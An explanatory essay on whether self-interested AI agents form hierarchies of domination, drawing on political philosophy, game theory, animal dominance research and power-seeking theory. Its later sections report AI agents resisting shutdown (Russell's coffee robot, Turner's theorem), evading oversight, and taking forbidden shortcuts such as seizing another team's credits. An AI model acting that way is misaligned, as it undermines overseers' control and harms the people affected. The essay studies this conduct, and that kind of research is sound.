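# Do Self-Interested Artificial Agents Tend to Produce Hierarchies of Domination?

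## What the claim says: self-interest, hierarchy, domination and exploitation

An artificial agent is a computer program that takes in information about its situation and chooses actions. When many such agents share a market, a simulated world or a stock of resources, they form a kind of society. One claim about these societies is that agents serving only their own interests tend to form strict hierarchies, in which some control or exploit the rest. Political thinkers have argued about masters and slaves since the Roman republic, biologists have studied pecking orders for about a century, and game theorists began in the 1950s to work out how self-interested players act toward one another. All of this work is relevant to the claim, but the three fields use the same few words for different things.

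Sources differ in how far they support the claim. *Why even a civilisation of geniuses would still face capture*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes brilliant agents who take only individually rational steps, yet one of them still corners the computing power and crowds out the others. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, examine the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources, and find it unconvincing as it stands. The essay *Three Notions of “Power”* treats dominance as a simple evolved way for animals of limited intelligence to avoid harmful fights, and one that more capable agents would not rely on much.

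These writers are arguing about different versions of the claim. The weak version is that self-interested agents *can* produce domination, and one clear case is enough to establish it. The moderate version is that they *usually* do so under common conditions. Establishing this requires a list of the conditions, evidence that they are common, and a count of how often domination results under them. The strong version is that self-interested agents *almost always* produce domination, and any large, ordinary class of settings where they don't would refute it. People can easily mistake a vivid example, which supports the weak version, for proof of the strong one.

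The claim that self-interested agents "tend to" produce domination is about frequency, so it depends on which cases are counted. Suppose that selfish agents end in domination in nine out of ten simulated worlds where nobody can leave, and in one out of ten where everybody can. Whether they tend towards domination overall depends on what share of the relevant worlds allow agents to leave. An experimenter who builds only worlds without an exit has therefore partly chosen the result.

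### Self-interest in a program

A self-interested agent here is one that acts only for its own reward, task or survival, and considers the interests of others only when they affect those aims. The three aims often coincide in people, but a program can pursue one without the others.

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts so that actions that earned high rewards become more likely. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained groups of six agents this way. Each agent had its own neural network and learned from its own reward, which did not include the other agents' rewards.

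A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text, chooses actions over many steps, usually with a memory and tools such as a web browser. It usually gets its purpose from someone who assigns it a task in words, such as buying a list of parts as cheaply as possible. If it pursues that task and gives no weight to the sellers' interests, it is self-interested in the task sense.

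An agent that acts to survive chooses actions that keep it running or get it copied. The purchasing agent need not do this. If it places its order and then shuts down as instructed, it has put its task ahead of its survival. The agents that Rachum and colleagues trained maximise reward, but no move in their game could lengthen or shorten an agent's existence. A computer worm that copies itself from machine to machine persists without learning from any reward.

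A reward does not always make an agent selfish. If an engineer sets every agent's reward to the group's total, each agent maximises its own reward by helping the others. Dominance rankings can also emerge without any reward, as in DomWorld, an older simulation of primate groups that Rachum and colleagues describe. Its agents attack or flee according to fixed rules, so a ranking alone is not evidence that any agent was pursuing self-interest.

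### Hierarchy and dominance

A hierarchy is a lasting, asymmetric ordering of agents. It is strict if every pair has a higher and a lower member and the ranking contains no cycles, such as A above B, B above C, and C above A. Six agents make fifteen pairs, and since each pair can go either way, there are 2^15, or 32,768, possible sets of results. Only 720 of these are strict rankings. If coin tosses decided every pair, about one group of six in 45 would have a strict ranking. So when strict rankings turn up often, something other than chance is producing them, but it need not be domination.

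"Dominance" and "domination" are often confused. Biologists speak of a dominance relationship when one animal in a pair regularly acts aggressively and the other yields. Rachum and colleagues measured this in artificial agents using only their past behaviour. They took the share of encounters in which each member of a pair made the aggressive move, subtracted one share from the other, and recorded a dominance relationship when the gap exceeded 0.55.

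### Domination as unchecked power

In political philosophy, domination concerns what one party *could* do to another. Philip Pettit, who has done most to revive the Roman version of the idea, counts an agent as interfering in a person's choice if it removes an option, replaces it with a different one (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresents it, or credibly threatens to do any of these (*Domination and Subordination*, 2026). One agent dominates another's choice when it has the power to interfere more or less at will, even if it never uses that power. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking about the government but lets the worker say anything at election time. The employer still dominates the worker's choice, because the worker can speak freely only with the employer's permission.

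Pettit also separates domination from subordination, the philosopher Niko Kolodny's term for standing below someone in a social ranking. Subordination requires that the parties register it in some way, but the weaker party can be dominated without registering it and may discover only years later that they were in someone's power.

Frank Lovett, a political theorist in the same tradition, defines domination in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010) as dependence on a social relationship in which another person or group wields arbitrary power. Blunt (2015), in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination*, draws on Pettit and Lovett to set out four conditions for domination: each party's actions depend partly on the other's; one party has more power; the weaker party would lose an unreasonable amount by leaving; and the weaker party cannot check the stronger. That loss deserves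 special attention with artificial agents, because whoever builds their world determines how large it is.

Two of these conditions remain in dispute. One is the imbalance of power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) reports that Lovett dropped this condition after Andreas Schmidt described two equally skilled gunslingers in a lawless place, each able to kill the other. Schmidt thinks they dominate each other. In *Does domination require unequal power?*, MacRae disagrees and keeps inequality in the definition. The dispute matters little here, because a claim about *hierarchies* of domination requires an imbalance of power anyway, and two evenly matched gunslingers don't form a hierarchy even if they dominate each other.

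The dispute over what makes power "arbitrary" matters more in practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, Lovett regards power as non-arbitrary if effective, commonly known rules reliably control it, whereas Pettit requires that the people subject to the power control it themselves, directly or indirectly. An agent might run a shared server under published rules that favour it heavily but that it cannot break. The other agents would be dominated by Pettit's test, because they have no say over the rules, but not by Lovett's, even though they may do very badly. Rules that favour one agent but still bind it are easy to write in software, so the two tests could give opposite verdicts on the same experiment.

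Domination can also be defined too broadly. If the ability to interfere were enough, every strong person would dominate every weaker neighbour, and the claim about artificial agents would be trivially true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on domination discusses this as the problem of "cheap domination". The philosopher Marilyn Friedman proposed to count only actual or attempted interference, but then Pettit's indulgent employer would not count as dominating anyone. It seems better to count only the interference an agent could carry out without facing a serious penalty. On this definition, an agent that could delete another's files but would promptly lose its access for doing so does not dominate it.

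Pettit requires the dominator to know of its power, and Lovett restricts domination to agents that act on beliefs and desires. A small network that has learned to press against one rival and yield to another fits these definitions poorly, though a language-model agent that can list its own permissions and plan around them fits better. Pettit also considers domination bad only when humans suffer it. One can still apply the structure of the definition to programs, where one program depends on another that can interfere with it at will and without effective check, and leave open whether this wrongs anybody.

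### Exploitation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) describes exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them. The victim may still gain from the deal. For example, a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water is better off than if there were no seller, but worse off than if the seller charged a fair price.

It is hard to say what makes the price unfair. An unequal split of the gains can't be the reason, because by that test the thirsty hiker is exploiting the seller. If the hiker values staying alive at $1 million, the sale creates about $1 million of benefit and the hiker gets 99.9% of it. Alan Wertheimer suggested comparing the price with the one a competitive market would produce, without special pressure or hidden information. Nicholas Vrousalis dropped fairness and tied exploitation to domination, arguing that the exploiter uses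 power over someone to enrich itself. Richard Arneson replied that a sandwich seller also profits from a customer's hunger, and that nothing seems wrong with this if the price is fair. I think most readers would agree that Arneson's argument is stronger, and it gives a reason to treat exploitation and domination as separate concepts.

### Four cases

If a hen regularly steps back from the feeder when a certain rival arrives, the two have a dominance relationship, and the first hen eats less when food is short. It is doubtful whether this is also domination. In a closed pen the first hen cannot leave and nothing checks the rival, which satisfies much of Blunt's list, but the list also requires the rival to know its own power, and it is a stretch to say that a hen does. Nor is it exploitation, which requires unfairness, because a hen cannot be accused of being unfair.

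A project coordinator assigns work to five colleagues, any of whom can leave without losing much. This hierarchy may last for years without anyone in it being dominated. But if the coordinator becomes the only person with the project's records and passwords, anyone who leaves loses everything they built. The relation has then started to turn into domination, even though no one has behaved any differently yet.

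The standard example in the republican literature is the kind master, whom the law allows to whip his slaves for no reason but who mostly leaves them alone. He dominates them completely while rarely interfering with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on republicanism points out that a slave who learns to read the master's moods will suffer less interference but be no freer. Domination among artificial agents is therefore hard to detect from records of their actions, because a record in which the strong agent never harms the weak one fits goodwill, effective checks and total domination equally well. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to intervene, for example by giving the strong agent a reason to interfere and seeing whether anything stops it.

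In the last case, a boat owner finds a drowning swimmer and demands $100,000 for a rescue. Both gain, and most people would call it exploitation. It is not a hierarchy, because the two have only just met and will part once they reach the dock. Whether it is domination depends on the details. The swimmer can hardly walk away, but the boat owner arguably does nothing on Pettit's list of interferences, since the offer adds an option, though at an exorbitant price. Dorothea Gädeke, in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, raises a related doubt about one-off encounters, where someone briefly has the chance to interfere but lacks the social backing that a slaveholder has. The doubt disappears if the swimmer must then work off the price under the rescuer's orders. Blunt counts debt bondage as domination even where no law recognises it.

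| Case | Unequal shares | Stable ranking | Domination | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hen that yields at the feeder | Yes, if food is short | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Coordinator whom others may leave | Not necessarily | Yes | No | No |
| Kind master with unlimited authority | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes | Only if he profits unfairly |
| Sole rescuer who charges a fortune | Depends on the value put on a life | No | Disputed | Yes |

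### Two games

Game theory models situations in which each party's result depends on what the others choose. Two small games recur in the arguments about self-interested agents. In the tables below, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two arrested robbers, who can each stay silent (cooperate with the other) or confess (defect).

| | B cooperates | B defects |
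|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A scores more by defecting whatever B does: 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B. So both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. The players need not be selfish in the everyday sense. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes, agents who rationally pursue any goals can end up worse off than if they had cooperated, provided the payoffs have this structure.

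In this game, self-interested players harm one another and all end up equally badly off, with none ranking above another. This is a reason to be wary of treating every failure of cooperation as a step towards domination.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also covers a version in which either player may decline to play, and both then receive a payoff between 1 and 3. If that payoff is 2, a player facing a defector gets 2 by leaving but only 1 by defecting. Adding the option to leave therefore means mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, even though the players are as self-interested as before.

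Chicken, which biologists call hawk-dove, models a contest in which each side wants to press while the other yields, and a clash is the worst result for both. Rachum and colleagues used these payoffs:

| | B plays dove (yields) | B plays hawk (presses) |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays dove (yields)** | 0, 0 | −2, 5 |
| **A plays hawk (presses)** | 5, −2 | −10, −10 |

Here the best move is the opposite of the other player's. Playing hawk against a dove earns 5 instead of 0, and playing dove against a hawk loses 2 instead of 10. That gives two equilibria in which one player plays hawk and the other plays dove, and both are unequal even though the players start out identical. In a third equilibrium, each player randomly plays hawk with probability 5/13 and averages about −0.77, because sometimes both play hawk.

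If the same two players meet repeatedly, they could settle into fixed roles, with one getting 5 and the other −2 every time. They could also take turns, for an average of 1.5 each. Turn-taking needs no goodwill, because neither player gains in any round by breaking the pattern alone. Self-interest is therefore compatible with both a permanent ranking and strict equality, and the payoffs do not determine which one appears. The outcome also depends heavily on what the agents can see and remember. In the experiment by Rachum and colleagues, an agent observed only its opponent's identity. It could not know who had pressed last time, so it could learn a fixed habit towards each rival but could not take turns.

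Even a permanent ranking in Chicken falls short of domination, because both players have the same moves and the same power to hurt each other. The player that always yields could switch to hawk at any time, which would lower its own payoff by 8 points and its superior's by 15.

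## Whether a self-interested agent has reason to seek power over others

An agent might want power over others for its own sake or as a means to something else. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun rejected the idea that AI systems would want power for its own sake. They argued that intelligence helps an agent reach its goals but does not supply them, and that it does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. People associate intelligence with dominance because intelligence helped the primate ancestors of humans gain rank and reproduce. Among Asian elephants, which are also intelligent, females live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. AI systems did not evolve under natural selection, so Zador and LeCun expect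 them to have no drive to dominate.

They may be right about the drive, unless competition among AI systems ends up selecting for one. But there is another argument for expecting agents to seek power over others, and it does not need a drive at all. It has four premises:

1. The agent has goals that reach into the future.
2. Resources and freedom of action help with most such goals.
3. Other agents hold those resources or threaten that freedom.
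4. Ruling the other agents works better than trading with them, avoiding them or removing them.

If all four are true of an agent, it has a reason to rule others even if rank means nothing to it.

### The coffee robot

The AI researcher Stuart Russell defended this kind of reasoning against Zador and LeCun in a Facebook thread, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A nearby human has a small chance of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, although nobody gave it hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

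Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human interferes with probability 0.01. The robot's expected payoff is 0.99 if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. Any positive probability of interference gives the robot a reason to press the button, because pressing it has no downside.

Zador disputed that last assumption, arguing that real humans retaliate and might build other robots to protect themselves. If pressing the button carried a 2% risk of ending the errand, the robot's expected value would be only 0.98, and it would do better not to press. Zador added that a robot too powerful to be threatened by retaliation would have gentler options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that pressing was still optimal in the case as described, and that a robot nobody can switch off is also something to avoid.

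LeCun argued that designers would have to be very foolish to leave safeguards out of a powerful machine's objective, or to make them impossible to add later. Russell replied that Facebook had itself maximised clicks before it changed course, so people do give powerful systems the wrong objective. An agent whose objective includes human safety is not self-interested in the sense used here, so this exchange is about whether anyone would build a purely self-interested agent, not what such an agent would do. LeCun also argued that machines are vulnerable to physical attack and that specialised machines could police rogue ones. These points are more relevant because both vulnerability and policing make aggression riskier.

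LeCun also held that instrumental subgoals are much weaker than built-in drives, and asked why orangutans do not try to dominate if such subgoals are so strong. But orangutans are solitary and have little use for subordinates, so we would not expect them to seek dominance even if instrumental subgoals were strong.

Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who moderated the thread, thought the main disagreement was over whether people can handle the mismatch between a machine's objectives and their own. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was not.

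Neither side was describing a hierarchy, however. Russell's robot has no use for the human's obedience and simply gets rid of the human.

### Goals that reach into the future

LeCun pointed out that the coffee robot has no further reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives the similar example of an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. If it stopped to hoard resources or improve its own mind, the milk would arrive later.

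Some tasks have no clear end. Elliot Olds, another participant in the Facebook thread, gave the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible in the stock market. Every extra day of trading could add to the total, so shutting the AI down always means losing possible earnings. Whoever assigns the task therefore has a lot of influence over whether the agent has any use for lasting power.

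An agent would also have to keep its goals for them to guide it later. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. Gallow finds a modest tendency towards keeping them in simple cases. Suppose an agent can keep its present desires and later choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. Two of the three possible outcomes involve keeping its desires, so if each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, there is a two-in-three chance that keeping them is best.

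### Turner's theorem

Instrumental convergence is the idea that the same means are useful for many different goals. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, set out an early version in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012. Bostrom's list of such means consists of self-preservation, preserving one's goals, improving one's own thinking, better technology and more resources, and does not include power over other agents.

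Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the idea into a theorem. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. An agent moves between states, each of which carries a reward, and the power of a state *s* is

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V\**(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

*R*(*s*) is the reward for being in the current state, *s*, and *V\**(*s*) is the total reward from acting optimally from that state on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the current state, and the factor in front converts the total into an average per step.

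In a small example, an agent can go left to end state A, or right to a junction that leads to end states B, C and D. It stays forever in the end state it reaches, and is patient enough that only that state's reward matters. If the four rewards come independently from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to be the best, so the best one is on the right three times in four. If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, A has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

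Counting gives the same result without relying on chance. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four end states, and only 6 of them put the 4 at A. In their general proof, Turner and colleagues swap the rewards of A and B, which turns every assignment that makes A best into one that makes going right best. Going right must therefore be optimal for at least half of the assignments. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised this minimum to three-quarters for an environment like this one.

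Being shut down is usually a single end state, while staying on leaves many others within reach. Turner and colleagues therefore conclude that, for most reward functions, an optimal agent avoids shutdown. The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man, even if the reward has nothing to do with the game's usual score, because dying leads to one "game over" screen while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities.

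### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers agents that act optimally in finite environments they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to generalise, but acknowledge that trained systems, even superhuman ones, are rarely optimal in complex environments.

A larger problem is that the theorem counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, whereas training makes some goals much more likely than others. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, compares this to someone who can help an old lady across the street or rob her. Swapping the values of the two outcomes turns a helper into a robber, but that doesn't show that the helper could easily have been a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more rearrangements in which the person prefers a crime, without making a crime any more likely.

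Thorstad also shows that the result depends on how one models the environment. In one variant, the single shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can never leave, in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. One could object that a sensible agent would see all those states as much the same, but this objection also weakens the argument about shutdown, which relied on the number of states to predict what the agent will do.

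Power in this theorem means having options, which ruling others may or may not provide. Suppose that end state A is ruling another agent, and that B, C and D are three different trading arrangements with it. The same calculation now favours trade three times in four. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they write that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why seeking power disempowers other agents. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* extends the definition to several agents and finds that power becomes scarcer as the agents become more advanced. However, this result assumes that the agents are in conflict, because it applies to constant-sum games, in which any gain for one agent is a loss for the others.

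### Useful to have, but not always worth pursuing

Gallow's main criticism is that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, yet few try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. An agent must also weigh the downsides of pursuing power, its chance of success and what else it could do.

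Thorstad draws the same distinction with the example of a bank robbery. He has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. That reason does not apply to self-interested agents, which by definition do not value those things for their own sake. Gallow's version still applies to them, because it depends only on drawbacks and alternatives.

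To see how much follows from rationality alone, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires. Given any two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. When a decision has more options or several stages, the agent is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later.

The last of these biases can work against survival, even though it sounds like a desire for power. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it lives. More of its possible plans begin with roulette, so random desires favour playing. Eliminating other agents need not produce more choices either, since other agents often force decisions on those around them. In a comment on a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow noted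 that plans for seeking power are more numerous but less predictable, so two of the biases conflict, and it is unclear which is stronger.

Gallow models an agent's desires as random because Bostrom's argument is supposed to work without any knowledge of what the agent wants, though this is a strange way to model a trained agent. Gallow's criticism doesn't rule out that some goals make conquest worthwhile in some circumstances.

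### Ruling, trading, avoiding or removing

Even an agent that needs more power may not need subordinates. John Wentworth's *Three Notions of "Power"* separates dominance, bargaining power and the ability to get what one wants. Zhu Di, a fifteenth-century emperor of China, had dominance: foreign envoys made a show of submission to him, yet he often sent them home with gifts worth more than those they had brought. Kevin Systrom, who co-founded Instagram, had bargaining power after Facebook bought it for $1 billion, but little dominance, since the company had only 13 employees. Benjamin Jesty, an English farmer, had the third kind of power in 1774, when he protected his family from smallpox by deliberately infecting them with cowpox. Louis XV of France, who had far more authority and wealth, died of smallpox that same year.

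A reader of Wentworth's post objected that dominance underlies defence, law and taxation, and will therefore remain crucial among more intelligent agents. The objection is good where nothing enforces agreements, because a strong agent has little reason to trade for what it can safely take. Where taking would use a lot of resources or be risky, trade may be the better choice.

An example with invented numbers shows how an agent's choice between paying, subduing and removing another agent can change. The first agent needs a job done that is worth 10 to it, and the second would do it for 4. Subduing and guarding the second agent would cost 5. Removing it would cost 2 and free up hardware worth 3.

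| Choice | Original costs | Subduing and guarding cost only 2 | The agent can do the job itself at a cost of 1 | Creates a hierarchy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | **6** | 6 | 6 | Not by itself |
| Rule | 5 | **8** | 5 | Yes |
| Remove | 1 | 1 | **10** | No |
| Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 9 | No |

The agent is equally selfish in all three columns of numbers, but it trades in one, rules in another and removes its rival in the last. Ruling is its best option only when the other agent's work is hard to replace and obedience is easy to enforce. If both agents are software, monitoring the other may be easy, which favors ruling, but the agent may also find it easy to run a copy of itself to do the other's work, which weakens the reason to rule. An agent that has no use for others is not necessarily safer for them, since it may either ignore or destroy them, but neither produces a lasting hierarchy.

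An agent could also come to dominate others without having a reason to rule them. Suppose it buys up all the spare computing power to protect its own task, so other agents can run only on its machines. It can cut them off at will, and they can neither leave nor stop it. On Pettit's account, the agent dominates them even though it wanted only the machines.

### Tests with language models

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language-model agents into a simulation based on Sugarscape, a classic model of agents gathering food on a grid. Their grid was 30 by 30 squares. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and it died if it ran out. Agents could share energy, reproduce, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. The instructions described these rules but did not tell the agents to survive.

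In the harshest test, two agents began next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%.

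These percentages fit six trials per condition, so GPT-4o went from five attacks to one. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in this test. If the attacks came from a stable instinct, one added sentence also shouldn't change the attack rate so much.

In another test, agents had to fetch treasure, and in some trials they had to cross a poison zone to reach it. The instructions warned that an agent stepping on poison would die soon. When agents had to cross the poison, compliance fell from 100% to 33.3% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but stayed at 100% for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An agent that cared only about the treasure might also refuse to cross if it expected to die on the way.

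The simulation barely tests whether agents want subordinates, because its agents could kill each other but had no direct way to subdue or tax each other. *Human Values Matter* (2026), which studies a community of language-model agents, classifies an attack as self-preservation if its aim is to get the minimum needed to survive. It reserves "power-seeking" for acts such as attacking when already well supplied, or pushing factories to merge to control wages. By that standard, the attacks between two starving agents were not power-seeking.

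More recent tests place a single agent in realistic office or computing work. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, had seven leading models administer a Linux computer across 2,800 tasks. They looked for agents that acquired resources, evaded oversight or resisted termination beyond what the task required. After correcting for errors by the AI judges, they estimated rates of such behavior between 0 and about 5%, depending on the model. When they explicitly prompted models to seek power, their method detected the power-seeking every time.

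In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that was usually forbidden. In one task, an agent had to keep cloud services running despite a budget shortfall, and could take credits from another team without the required approval. The models took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of them. These models had all learned to follow human instructions, so the low rates are weak evidence of how an agent that gives no weight to others would behave.

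When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the official route, the models took the shortcut in 37 of 210 runs, up from 4 of 210. When the shortcut was permitted, the rate was 7.6 percentage points lower if it was useless than if it was useful. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. This pattern fits Russell's account, in which an agent takes control of something because it helps with the task, better than it fits a general appetite for power. Models did not always take the shortcut when the official route was blocked. In the budget task, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

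## How dominance rankings form and what they cost the lowest-ranked

A lasting ranking can form even among agents that have no use for subordinates. Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe, a Norwegian schoolboy, watched the hens on a farm and noticed that if hen A pecked hen B, hen B did not peck hen A. According to *Universality out of order* (Holme, 2022), the upper hen was not necessarily stronger, bigger or older. Two hens seemed to settle which ranked higher when they first met, and that order lasted unless some rare incident reversed it. Schjelderup-Ebbe published these observations in 1913, and "pecking order" later became an everyday phrase.

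The game of Chicken explains why such an arrangement lasts. Once both hens expect the same one to press, neither gains by changing her behaviour alone. The reverse arrangement would be just as stable, so the game does not explain which hen ends up on top. It also covers only two hens at a time. If the fifteen pairs in a flock of six each settled their game independently, a ranking without cycles would appear only about 2.2% of the time. Strict rankings are much more common than that in small groups of animals, so something must link the outcomes of different pairs.

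### Strength and earlier fights

If hens differ in strength and the stronger one always wins, their contests produce a strict ranking, in which the strongest hen beats all the others, the second strongest beats all but her, and so on.

The result of one fight may also affect an animal's later fights. In a winner effect, winning makes an animal more likely to win its next contest, even against a new opponent, and in a loser effect, losing makes it more likely to lose again. *Game theory in biology* describes these effects as common but not universal. *Female Dominance over Males in Primates* cites evidence for them in insects, fish, reptiles and mammals, including humans, and notes that recent losers often have raised levels of the stress hormones corticosteroids. Through these effects, an animal that wins its first fight by luck could come to outrank others that were originally its equals.

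Both explanations work well for two animals and much less well for four. *The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies* (Chase and Lindquist, 2016) describes an experiment in which researchers put two cichlid fish together until one dominated, separated them for two weeks so that they forgot each other, and then reunited them. The same fish dominated both times in 94% of pairs. When groups of four went through the same procedure, the same fish dominated both times in 75% of pairs, and only 27% of the groups formed the same ranking again. If the six pairs in each group had been as repeatable as isolated pairs, about 69% of the groups (0.94 to the sixth power) would have done so.

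The loser effect was also weaker in groups. Fish that had already lost a contest went on to lose 87% of later contests in isolated pairs, but only 59% in groups of four, which is not significantly different from chance.

Chase and Lindquist suggest that groups become ranked because cycles, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A, don't last. In 14 groups of four hens, cycles among three hens lasted an average of 5.2 aggressive interactions, while arrangements of three hens without a cycle lasted 54.3. They then simulated groups that start with random results and break cycles much faster than they form them. These groups had strict rankings most of the time, even though no simulated animal was stronger than any other. The simulation does not explain why a hen breaks a cycle, and Chase and Lindquist knew of only one data set detailed enough to test the simulation's rule.

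More recent evidence appears to favour individual differences. Reinwald, Ghanayem and colleagues (2026), in *Individual differences drive social hierarchies in male mouse societies*, tracked 79 male mice living in groups of nine or ten. They ranked the mice by which one backed out when two met head-on in a narrow tube. The researchers then reshuffled the groups and found a correlation of 0.57 between a mouse's ranks in its first and second groups. Many of the mice had shared cages before, so some of this stability could come from remembered encounters.

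The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. If two rankings agree on the order of 75% of pairs and disagree on 25%, the simplest measure of rank correlation is 0.5, the first share minus the second. Reinwald and colleagues used a different measure that usually gives somewhat higher values, so the mice were probably about as consistent as the fish. In both species, an animal's own qualities influenced its rank, but circumstance also mattered a lot.

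### Rankings among identical agents

Simulations can remove individual differences entirely. In *Towards the integration of social dominance and spatial structure*, Hemelrijk (2000) gave every agent in the DomWorld simulation the same starting "dominance value" of 15. Agents wander, stay near the group, and may fight when they come close to each other. An agent's chance of winning is its own dominance value divided by the sum of both values. After a fight, the winner's value rises and the loser's falls by the same amount.

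The more surprising the result, the more the values change. If agents with values of 1 and 2 fight, the weaker one has a one-in-three chance of winning. If it loses, as expected, the values become 0.67 and 2.33, and its chance in a rematch drops to 22%. If it wins, the values become 1.67 and 1.33, making it the favourite, with a 56% chance. Early luck can therefore turn into a lasting advantage, but an upset can still reverse it.

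A second parameter, the intensity of aggression, scales all of these changes. Hemelrijk (2002) raised only this intensity in *Self-Organization and Natural Selection in the Evolution of Complex Despotic Societies*, and a fairly equal society became a despotic one, with large differences in the ability to win. Losers fled to the edge of the group, which left the winners in the middle even though no agent preferred the centre. This placed each agent near others of similar rank, so upsets happened mostly between near-equals and changed little, which made the ranking more stable.

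Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk (2022), in *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure*, consider the winner and loser effects a simpler explanation for strict rankings than the one people often give, which is that animals can work out that if A beats B and B beats C, A will probably beat C. But DomWorld's designer wrote those effects into the model's rules, and its agents pursue no reward, so the model cannot show whether agents that start with no such rules, and learn only from their own rewards, would form a ranking.

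### Six agents that learn

Rachum and colleagues trained 300 populations of six agents to play Chicken, and agents played only within their own population. In each episode, the program paired the agents at random, and each pair played one round. Rewards ranged from 5 for an agent that pressed while its opponent yielded to −10 for each agent when both pressed. Each agent saw only its opponent's ID number. Every agent had its own neural network, which a standard learning algorithm adjusted after every 512 episodes.

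The agents learned to press against some opponents and yield to others. Rachum and colleagues counted 248 distinct hierarchies across the 300 populations. Of these, 231 (93%) were strict rankings, compared with the 2.2% expected by chance, and the other 17 contained cycles.

Chance apparently determined which agent came out on top. Six agents can be strictly ranked in 720 ways. If each of 300 populations had a ranking drawn at random, the expected number of different rankings would be about 246, very close to the 248 hierarchies in the experiment.

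The strictness of the rankings is harder to explain, because the rewards in one pair do not depend on what happens in another. If each agent had learned from each opponent separately, the fifteen pairs would have settled independently and most populations would have contained cycles. What an agent learned from one opponent must therefore have affected how it treated others. The most likely reason is that each agent used a single network for all its opponents, so learning to press against one made it more inclined to press against others, a winner effect that nobody had programmed.

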